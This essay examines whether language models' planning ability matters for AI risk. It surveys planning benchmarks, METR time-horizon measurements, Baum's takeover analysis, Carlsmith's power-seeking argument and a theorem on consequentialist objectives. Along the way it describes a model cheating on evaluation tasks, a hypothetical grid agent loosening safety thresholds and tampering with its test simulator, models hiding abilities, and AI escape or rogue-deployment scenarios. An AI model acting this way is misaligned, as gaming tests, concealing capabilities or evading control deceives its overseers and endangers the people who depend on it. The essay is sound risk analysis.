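# Does AI Need to Plan Well to Cause Serious Harm?

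## What planning is and how well language models now do it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models. Developers now also connect these models to tools that let them run code, search the web or send messages. A model that uses tools to take actions is called an agent.

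Much of the worry about dangerous AI is about tasks that take many steps, such as breaking into a network or building a weapon, so it matters whether language models can plan. Some researchers hold that the models retrieve and recombine what they saw in training and cannot plan reliably, and some of them fear the models less for this reason. Others reply that a poor planner can still do plenty of damage, for instance by passing on dangerous knowledge or acting carelessly in many places at once. The two sides disagree about both what the models can do and how harm comes about, and the models' abilities have changed a lot since the dispute began.

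### Planning in the technical sense

Computer scientists studied planning for decades before language models existed, and they define it narrowly. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal and meets every precondition on the way. A planner is a program that finds plans.

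Suppose a truck is in Leeds, and a parcel in York has to get to Hull. The possible actions are driving, which requires a road and fuel; loading, which requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same city; and unloading, which requires the parcel to be on the truck. The plan is to drive to York, load the parcel, drive to Hull and unload it. If the first two steps were swapped, the plan would fail because the truck would still be in Leeds when it was time to load the parcel in York.

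If a second parcel has to go from Leeds to York and the truck has fuel for only two drives, each delivery is still easy by itself. But a driver who leaves Leeds with an empty truck to collect the first parcel from York ends up in Hull with no fuel, and the second parcel is still in Leeds. The plan that works is to load the second parcel before leaving Leeds, drop it in York and pick up the first one there. Interactions like this make planning hard. With a dozen trucks and hundreds of parcels, there are too many possible sequences for any program to try them all.

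Planning competence is the ability to find such a sequence of dependent steps, carry it out, and repair it when something goes wrong. The truck in the puzzle never breaks down, so puzzles like this test only the ability to find the steps. Carrying out and repairing a plan need a different kind of test, and the evidence on them has come from different research groups than the evidence on finding one.

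### Approximate retrieval and the first tests

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has spent his career studying planning, took a sceptical view in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. He argued that a language model answers by approximate retrieval, which means it reconstructs patterns from its training text instead of working the problem out. Its answer is often right when the training text contained something close enough.

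Kambhampati explains how a system can know so much and still plan badly by separating two things that a planner needs. One is knowledge of the domain, meaning the actions, their preconditions and effects, the usual recipes and past cases. The other is the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan that someone can execute and that accounts for all the interactions between its parts. A model could recite everything there is to know about trucks, fuel and parcels and still leave the Leeds parcel behind. The gap is easy to miss when nobody follows the plan exactly as written. A model's "wedding plan" looks fine because the couple will fix any clashes themselves. Kambhampati also gives the example of travel-planning books, mostly extracted from language models, that disappointed buyers who tried to use them.

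In the summer of 2022, Kambhampati's group tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, on problems from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. In one domain, Blocks World, the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement. GPT-3 did badly. The group repeated the tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and saw some improvement, with GPT-4 producing a correct plan for about 30% of the Blocks World problems and fewer in other domains.

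To test whether GPT-4 was doing some planning or just retrieving better, the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects in the problems. This doesn't change a problem's logic or affect ordinary planning programs, but it removes most of the cues used by a system that relies on resemblance to familiar text. GPT-4's performance collapsed, and Kambhampati concluded that nothing in the studies showed it could generate executable plans by itself.

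Renaming is a good test but an imperfect one, because people would presumably also find a delivery problem harder if "drive" and "load" became gibberish. A drop in performance after renaming shows that the model was using the meaning of the words, but it doesn't show what else the model was using. A near-total drop is much stronger evidence for pure retrieval than a modest one.

Kambhampati also doubted the usual remedies. He argued that training a model further on planning problems only gives it more to retrieve from memory. Having a person prompt the model until it gets the answer right risks the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Kambhampati instead favoured letting the model propose plans and having a separate program check them, which looks similar to what coding agents now do when they write software and run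 the tests.

### The same test on newer models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder problems based on the planning competition. They took eight domains from its 2023 edition, including Blocks World, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a transport domain, and generated 45 new tasks in each, so the tasks themselves could not have appeared in any model's training data. The new Blocks World tasks have up to 477 blocks and plans of over a thousand steps, compared with at most 5 blocks and 16 steps in an older, widely used set for language models.

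Each model received the formal description of the domain and the task, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools. A program called a validator then checked the model's plan step by step and rejected it at the first unmet precondition, without giving the model feedback. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners on the same 360 tasks, allowing each 30 minutes per task. One was LAMA, a common baseline, and the other two had won tracks of the 2023 competition. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran everything again.

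| System | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner with normal names and came within three tasks of it with random ones. The drop in performance from using random names was nearly total in 2023, but it was 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several of the valid plans exceeded 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729. Small errors compound in plans that long. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being correct, a 200-step plan would be entirely correct only about 13% of the time.

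Gemini 3.1 Pro might have solved the disguised tasks by recognising familiar domains, so Corrêa and colleagues read its written reasoning to check. They found that it often identified a domain from its structure, working out, for instance, that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. It did this consistently in four of the eight domains, where it may have drawn on strategies it had read about, and never in the other four. When the names were removed, the model lost 7 of its 104 solved tasks in the recognised domains and 7 of 141 in the unrecognised ones. If its success depended mainly on recognition, one would expect a larger loss in the unrecognised domains, but the proportion lost there was slightly smaller.

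A system that can pick a suitable method and run it correctly for hundreds of steps on a problem it has never seen has most of what Kambhampati found missing in GPT-4. This holds even if the models are retrieving general methods and applying them, as a defender of approximate retrieval could still argue. In Blocks World, for example, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the target from scratch, which is a well-known but inefficient method.

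These results count any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is a fundamentally harder problem, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage there. The language models' performance also varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in one domain with repetitive action patterns, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 against 31 in Rovers, a domain about managing resources. The language models also needed far more computing resources. The classical planners run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics chips. That difference would probably lead someone running a warehouse to choose a classical planner, but it matters less for judging what language models can do. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since these tests.

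Formal puzzles come with their rules written out, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, gives players no instructions, so they have to work out what each game is about by playing it. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI players for such games, the organisers recruited 486 members of the public without special training, had ten newcomers try each game, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Neither result fits the retrieval account comfortably, since the training text contains no solution to an open problem.

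### Time horizons

Most tests of how well AI agents carry out and repair plans come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

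To get these numbers, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With $t$ for the human time and $h$ for the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $b$ sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/b}$, which is always shorter. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, METR's figures for it, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted side by side, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a $b$ of about 0.8, and so a chance of roughly one in four on a task that takes a person eight hours. Push the curve to 99% and the horizon shrinks to about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, partly because it would need a great many tasks that short.

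The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, and results on individual tasks differ widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee who already knew the code would be quicker.

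The measure is relevant to planning because of METR's rule about what counts as a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as one, because each can be solved separately. The steps of a long task have to depend on one another, as when debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This requires the half of planning competence that involves repairing a plan when something goes wrong.

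Measured horizons have grown very fast. In METR's January 2026 figures, the 50% horizon is about three and a half minutes for an early version of GPT-4, two hours for OpenAI's later model o3, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March thought that forecast much too low. The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, the main result is that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length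 doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, because too few of them were long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 5 tasks out of 228 that take people 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, and the uncertainty becomes very large. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

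Cheating made measurement harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert, its time horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR excluded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not endorse any of the three figures. The November round adds much longer tasks, which should help, but the title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper still ends "and are getting harder to measure".

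Outside analysts have also examined the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend therefore looks solid, but the horizon estimates are rough enough that "about a working week" could easily mean two days or two weeks.

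### Where the gains thin out

In reply, sceptics now emphasise the difference between tidy tasks and real work rather than Blocks World, and a good deal of evidence supports them on this point.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how well agents do on the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Those research tasks are far shorter than a working week. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an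 employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the most emphasis on this gap. Naam reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026 and compares it with estimates from in-house work at OpenAI and Google of about 12 and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from another index, so it is not a METR measurement, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches model with model. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain by differences in method alone. Critics have responded that the index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be well ahead.

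If the 12 minutes and the 46% describe roughly the same kind of work, they suggest that success on messy work starts to slip on quite short tasks and then declines slowly with length, a pattern that a single horizon figure hides. With a hard limit on the number of steps, short tasks would go well and long ones would fail. The numbers therefore point mainly to low reliability, which is how often a system succeeds when it tries the same task repeatedly.

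GPT-5 is also unreliable on METR's tidier tasks. In the figures tdo quoted, its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR also found that on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task. How much these failures would hinder someone who can try again is a separate question.

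The other weakness is judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the part of the November round that asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a similar divide. Agents finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but they are significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

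This pattern would not have surprised Kambhampati in 2023, since the column recommended pairing a model that proposes plans with a program that checks them. Models now do more of the work on their own between checks, and in the competition puzzles the model did all of it.

### Two separate questions

A competence ceiling is a supposed upper limit on how long or how unfamiliar a chain of steps a model can plan and complete. So far, nobody has found one. Models have passed the limits that people proposed in 2023 for formal problems and checkable software, and METR sees no sign that the growth in time horizons is slowing. Current models fall short on work that is hard to check, but they are improving there too, and no one has shown that the shortfall is permanent. A safety argument that relies on a ceiling therefore depends on an unproven assumption about future models.

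Whether or not there is a limit to how well models can plan, we can ask which harms would become less likely if they never planned well. The answer depends on how each harm comes about, and in particular on who or what does the planning.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, for example by getting a model to write an attack on a hospital's computers. An accident is harm that neither the user nor the developer intended and that results from a system's error or misjudgement, as when an agent deletes a company's records because it mistook them for a spare copy. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. METR investigated an early form of it in the first half of 2026 and concluded that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission,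 but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Structural risk is harm that comes from the combined use of AI by many people and institutions, with no single act to blame. If thousands of lenders relied on the same model, one flaw in it could deny the same people credit everywhere, even though no lender or machine had planned it.

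## The case that weak planning makes AI less dangerous

In April 2023, the month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Kambhampati (2023) suggested in a Twitter thread that anyone afraid of the model going rogue and killing everybody should give it a simple planning problem, only a few steps long. The thread cited the Blocks World tests, in which disguising the words had cut GPT-4's success rate from about 30% to about 3%. Kambhampati repeated the suggestion in the Communications of the ACM column and called it tongue-in-cheek.

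The serious idea behind the joke is that going rogue is a planning problem, and a far harder one than stacking blocks. A puzzle wouldn't disable a rogue machine, which could give a wrong answer and carry on. But a system trying to escape its owners' control would need computers, money to pay for them and some way to avoid notice, all in an order that makes each step possible. It would also have to change the plan whenever somebody interfered. A system that can't rearrange a few blocks seems unlikely to manage that.

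Kambhampati's claim covered only planning "in autonomous mode", and the thread adds that a model's guesses can still be useful to a proper planning program, or to a person who understands the task. So the joke is about what GPT-4 could do alone, and doesn't address what someone with a plan could do with it. The joke also doesn't fit the newest models, which Corrêa and colleagues found to be about as good at such problems as the best planning programs. But better models don't refute the underlying argument that if AI systems could not plan, they could not take control from people.

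### What a takeover would require

Baum (2024) worked this argument out in detail in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*. Baum defines a takeover catastrophe as AI systems gaining control of the world, so that people can no longer shut them down, and then using that control in a way that kills most people or ruins their lives. The paper lists seven characteristics that AI systems may need to do this, drawn from earlier work, mainly Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and compares them with the language models of the time.

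| Characteristic | What the AI could do | Baum's view of the models of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raise its own abilities, for instance by copying itself or rewriting its code | Small gains in narrow areas; people still led the research |
| Strategizing | Plan for distant goals in a complex setting with intelligent opponents | Poor, even on basic tasks |
| Social manipulation | Get people to help it, knowingly or not | Substantial promise, though models often made things up |
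| Hacking | Break into computer systems despite human opposition | A useful tool for human hackers, but not an independent one |
| Technology research | Invent technology that gives it power over people | A help to human scientists, who still ran the projects |
| Economic productivity | Earn money, or automate work until people are unnecessary | Some promise, with doubtful business models |
| Dangerous goals | Pursue goals that lead to takeover and catastrophe | Unclear |

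With $C_1$ to $C_7$ standing for the rows of the table in order, Baum writes the risk $R$ as

$$R = P_T(C_1, \dots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

where $P_T$ is the probability that the systems are able to take over and $P_K$ is the probability that they would do so, with catastrophic results, if they were able to. Baum doesn't specify how the six abilities combine, because they depend on one another. Manipulating an employee, for example, is a common way to hack a company.

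Weak planning is reassuring on this account because the factors are multiplied. If $P_T$ is close to zero, $R$ is too, whatever the model's goals are. This matters because nobody can reliably read a model's goals, so nobody knows how to measure $P_K$ well. Baum judged that $P_T$ was low and perhaps very low, mainly because models did badly at strategizing, arguably the most important ability on the list. In one of Baum's examples, from early tests of GPT-4, researchers asked for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we".

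Baum put $P_T$ above zero because testers might have missed some abilities, the list of requirements might be wrong, and a model might be hiding what it can do. Hidden abilities are hard to rule out for any AI system, although hiding one from many testers over a long time would itself take a fair amount of strategizing.

Part of this evidence is Kambhampati's own, so Baum's finding doesn't independently confirm it. Baum's idea of strategizing is also much broader than what Blocks World tests, because it means making plans that survive intelligent opposition, and Blocks World has no opponent. Recent models have caught up on the puzzles but, as METR found, still lag at anticipating an adversary. Part of the evidence behind Baum's low estimate therefore no longer holds, and the rest concerns the harder half of strategizing.

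Baum anticipated that the estimate might not last, and recommended watching the abilities in the table for warning signs, holding off on drastic measures until some appear, and then being ready to act, for instance by halting further development. The paper also includes a hand-drawn curve in which risk rises with model size and then flattens, because at some size extra scale may stop adding ability. If this competence ceiling were below the level that takeover requires, language models would never reach that level, but Baum is clear that nobody knows where the curve flattens.

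Similar reasoning appears in policy advice. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that researchers and officials should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms because AI capable of threatening humanity is a long way off. Part of its evidence is a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which ran the survey, listed difficulty with long-term planning among the models' limitations. This argument is more fragile than Baum's because it sets priorities for the coming years and so depends on planning staying weak. The article's description of AI agents as less capable than a human research technician is already out of date.

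### Why the argument for power-seeking needs planning

Baum's list is a survey of what other people thought a takeover would need. The reason planning belongs on it is clearest in one of the best-known arguments that AI could cause such a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
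- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or losing power over people, such as what would happen if someone tried to switch the system off.

Many systems meet only some of these conditions. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, plans its moves but has no model of the world beyond the board. A thermostat doesn't plan. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet the planning condition either, unless it chose that plan to advance some objective of its own.

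A claim called instrumental convergence links these conditions to danger. Money, computing power, influence and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well for a bad goal will tend to find that securing them is part of the best plan. Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI in charge of an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town might die, but the harm would be limited to that town. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it.

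Planning makes the difference between those two versions of the grid. To start hacking, the system has to work out that more computers would improve its calculations, that better calculations would serve its goal, and that it must first get past somebody's security. A poor planner can't put together this chain of dependent steps. Without that chain, Carlsmith's bad objective produces the kind of harm that a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown does. Such harm can be terrible, but nothing is trying to stop people from cleaning it up. Carlsmith also argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and that people would probably notice and correct it well before it threatened everyone.

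This argument depends less on the philosophical dispute about retrieval than on whether a model's plans work. Carlsmith requires only behaviour close enough to planning that we can predict it by asking what would serve the system's objectives, whatever process produces that behaviour. A model that reconstructed excellent plans from its training text would meet this condition. Kambhampati's finding that GPT-4's plans mostly didn't work is therefore relevant.

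A system may be able to learn to seek power by trial and error, without planning for it, but in the real world it wouldn't get repeated attempts at overthrowing human control in which to learn what works. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The players learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps, although they earned rewards only for hiding or finding. It's unclear how much planning they did, since they could have found this tactic by trial and error during training. Carlsmith also explains that planning is so useful because it lets a system act well in new situations that offer little room for trial and error.

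Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The estimate assumes strong incentives to build planning systems, because so many of the tasks people want done, from running experiments to managing a business, seem to need them. Carlsmith would find it substantially comforting if other kinds of system could do those tasks just as well. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a more recent paper on the same claim, leaves open whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but predicts that people will choose to build more agentic systems anyway. If so, developers have every reason to remove any limit on planning that they can, and only a limit they can't remove would be comforting.

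### A proof that competence is the danger

Carlsmith's argument is informal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related argument mathematically and concludes that, under its conditions, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence and simple or random behaviour is safe. This is among the strongest statements of the view that weak planning makes AI less dangerous.

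Marklund and colleagues use the running example of a utility company whose coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. The company cares about many things, such as keeping the power on, protecting the equipment and preventing electrocutions. The paper represents all of these with a true reward $r^*$, which scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1. No one can write out $r^*$ in full, so the agent works towards a proxy reward $\hat r$, which in this example counts outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests.

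Both rewards score only the outcomes an agent brings about, not its methods, which is what "consequentialist" means in the paper's title. This lets a designer reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it is dangerous because the AI can use any method that gets a good score.

The agent then chooses a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving. If $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to outcome $o$, the agent picks

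$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\, \hat r(o)$$

that is, the policy with the best expected proxy score. The formula uses the true probabilities $\rho^*$, so this agent knows exactly how the grid will respond to anything it might do, and it never misses the best option. It is a perfect planner.

Such an agent would notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. Loosening the thresholds reduces outages, but the new settings might fail the simulation tests, so the agent changes the simulator too. Both parts of its score now look excellent, while the grid is heading for a catastrophic blackout. The company could ban this trick once somebody spotted it, but there would be too many others to list in advance.

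**What counts as a catastrophe.** Marklund and colleagues measure the agent against two baselines. One is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. The standard example is an untrained neural network with random settings. If it controls a humanoid robot, the robot falls over and lies there. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the highest average true reward that any uninformed policy can get. For the grid, $V_0$ is the value of the human staff carrying on as they do now, with an agent that contributes nothing.

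The other baseline is a superbly competent agent with an arbitrary goal, such as maximising the output of a random network. It would rearrange the world to get a high score, and there is no reason why that world would have people in it. The average true reward in this case is the primordial value, $\bar V$, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$, and Marklund and colleagues assume that both are close to zero while $V_0$ is well above them. They place a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere in between,

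$$\bar V + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma \;\le\; V^\dagger \;\le\; V_0$$

and call performance catastrophic when the expected true reward is below it.

**How much a safe goal has to contain.** The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a proxy must carry about the true reward if a perfect planner is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\right)$$

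The left side is the number of bits of information that $\hat r$ contains about $r^*$, which can't be more than the designer put in, whether through written rules or examples of human choices. On the right, $d(p\|q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Here it reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome when nearly all outcomes are bad. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried. The term $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages.

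A simplified version of the proof shows why the two terms multiply. The outcomes are cards, only a few of them safe, dealt at random into a thousand piles (corresponding to $p_{\text{att}} = 1/1000$). The agent will be able to reach only one pile, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will take the card in that pile with the highest proxy score. For the result to be safe, a safe card has to have the highest score in most of the piles, and the designer has to supply new information for each pile.

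Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary-goal baseline is one in a million, and even the most attainable outcome is within reach only one time in a billion. The distance term is then about 9 bits, so the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. That's a lot of information about human preferences, but not an obviously impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues reach an impossible amount for the grid by supposing that a single outcome, a full record of every prompt, log and data reading, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer would need millions or billions of them. But the distance term counts the bits needed to find *some* safe outcome, which could be far fewer than the bits needed to spell out one record in full if many records describe a safely running grid.

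The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. But people who think a blackout on Tuesday is bad will think the same of one on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, which sorts outcomes into groups with the same true reward and replaces the attainability of an outcome with that of a group. To argue that the requirement stays huge, they suppose that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which makes a whole group as hard to reach as a single outcome. However, at least one outcome in a broad group such as "the grid ran normally" ought to be attainable in almost any environment. Then $p_{\text{att}}$ would be close to 1 and the multiplier of a billion would disappear. The theorem would no longer show that writing a safe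 goal is very hard, though it might still be for other reasons.

The safety of uninformed behaviour follows from the definitions, not from the theorem, because the threshold $V^\dagger$ can't be higher than $V_0$, the value the best uninformed policy achieves. The substantive claim is the assumption that uninformed behaviour does much better than competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal. This is reasonable for the robot lying on the floor, but whether it holds elsewhere depends on what the robot is connected to.

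Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent between the two extremes can be useful. Their agent pursues the proxy reward but is penalized for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly it pursues the proxy. At $\lambda = 0$ it behaves like an uninformed agent, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the perfect planner. They show that however little information the designer can supply, the agent beats $V_0$ for some proxy and some $\lambda > 0$. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others in the actual environment.

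This result supports deliberate restraint better than it supports relying on a natural limit to planning. The penalty in the proof keeps the agent near behaviour already known to be benign, and it corresponds to things developers do on purpose, such as keeping a model close to its original version during training or stopping training early. A model that merely plans badly has no such constraint. It may have detailed information about the grid, optimise hard for its proxy and fail to predict how its changes interact. The theorems cover perfect planners and agents close to the best uninformed policies, but not agents that are well informed and plan badly. They may not cover many deployed systems either, since Marklund and colleagues note that models which no longer learn after release aren't explicitly maximising any reward, and they leave open when such models are safe.

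### When doing damage takes no skill

Marklund and colleagues expect an incompetent coding agent to cause only small hiccups at the utility, because it would need considerable skill just to get a pull request accepted. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other people normally review before it takes effect. In this example, the agent's random code is harmless because competent reviewers reject it.

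The conclusion changes if the same agent directly controls the grid. Suppose nobody checks its commands, and five of the thousand it can issue would black out a city. If it issues 100 commands at random, with no goal or plan, it has about a 39% chance of causing a blackout.

The mathematics is consistent with this case, but the reassuring interpretation of it isn't. $V_0$ is the value of the *best* uninformed policy, which for an agent at the controls is presumably to do nothing. Pressing buttons at random is also an uninformed policy, and its value could be far below the safety threshold. Marklund and colleagues say that all uninformed policies are about equally good in the settings they have in mind. That's plausible for a robot whose worst failure is falling over, but not for an agent that already holds powerful permissions.

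Their account of the blackout raises a similar doubt. Loosening a safety threshold can be a single edit to a settings file, and a mediocre agent could make it without understanding that the shutdowns were protecting the equipment. Tampering with the simulator so that the tests still pass takes more competence. A good planner is therefore more dangerous when tests would otherwise catch the change, but a poor planner can cause the same blackout when there are no tests or they don't cover the change.

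Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran AI models repeatedly on the same tasks to see what kind of failure to expect. They classed mistakes that were the same every time as bias, the kind of error a system consistently pursuing the wrong goal would make, and mistakes that varied between runs as variance. They call the share of total error that comes from variance error-incoherence. Whether this share rose or fell in larger models depended on the experiment, so they concluded that scale alone probably won't eliminate it. They expect AI to cause occasional industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour, but to be less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently.

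An AI system that can't stick to a goal is poorly suited to seizing power, but it can still be dangerous to a company that connects it to equipment. Carlsmith's containment argument still helps here, because an erratic agent won't fight the engineers who come to switch it off. But switching it off afterwards is little use if the damage takes a second and is irreversible. Carlsmith also mentions a partial exception to the idea that harm without planning doesn't spread. Pathogens and computer viruses plan nothing, yet they spread and are hard to clean up, because evolution or a human programmer has already built the spreading into them.

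### The limit of a model and the limit of a system

Even if language models had a low competence ceiling, systems built from them might have a higher one. Kambhampati himself proposes pairing a model with a program that checks its plans, which can produce good plans from a poor planner. Baum suggested that language models might supply the persuasion while other kinds of AI supply the strategizing, and thought it possible that language models would contribute to takeover risk mainly through such combinations. By 2022, researchers at Meta had combined a language model with planning algorithms to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal.

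Carlsmith's definition of planning allows for this too. One program could predict a company's future earnings, another could generate plans that score well on that prediction, a third could predict whether a panel of people would consider each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into tasks. Together these programs would do a chief executive's job, although none of them has the goal of running the company.

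A system can also reduce unreliability. The same Brookings article cites a study by Apple researchers who found that models failed on complicated versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The study was meant to show that the models did not really reason. Four months after the article, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system that solved the 20-disk version, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system had language models propose each move several times and accepted a move once it had enough votes.

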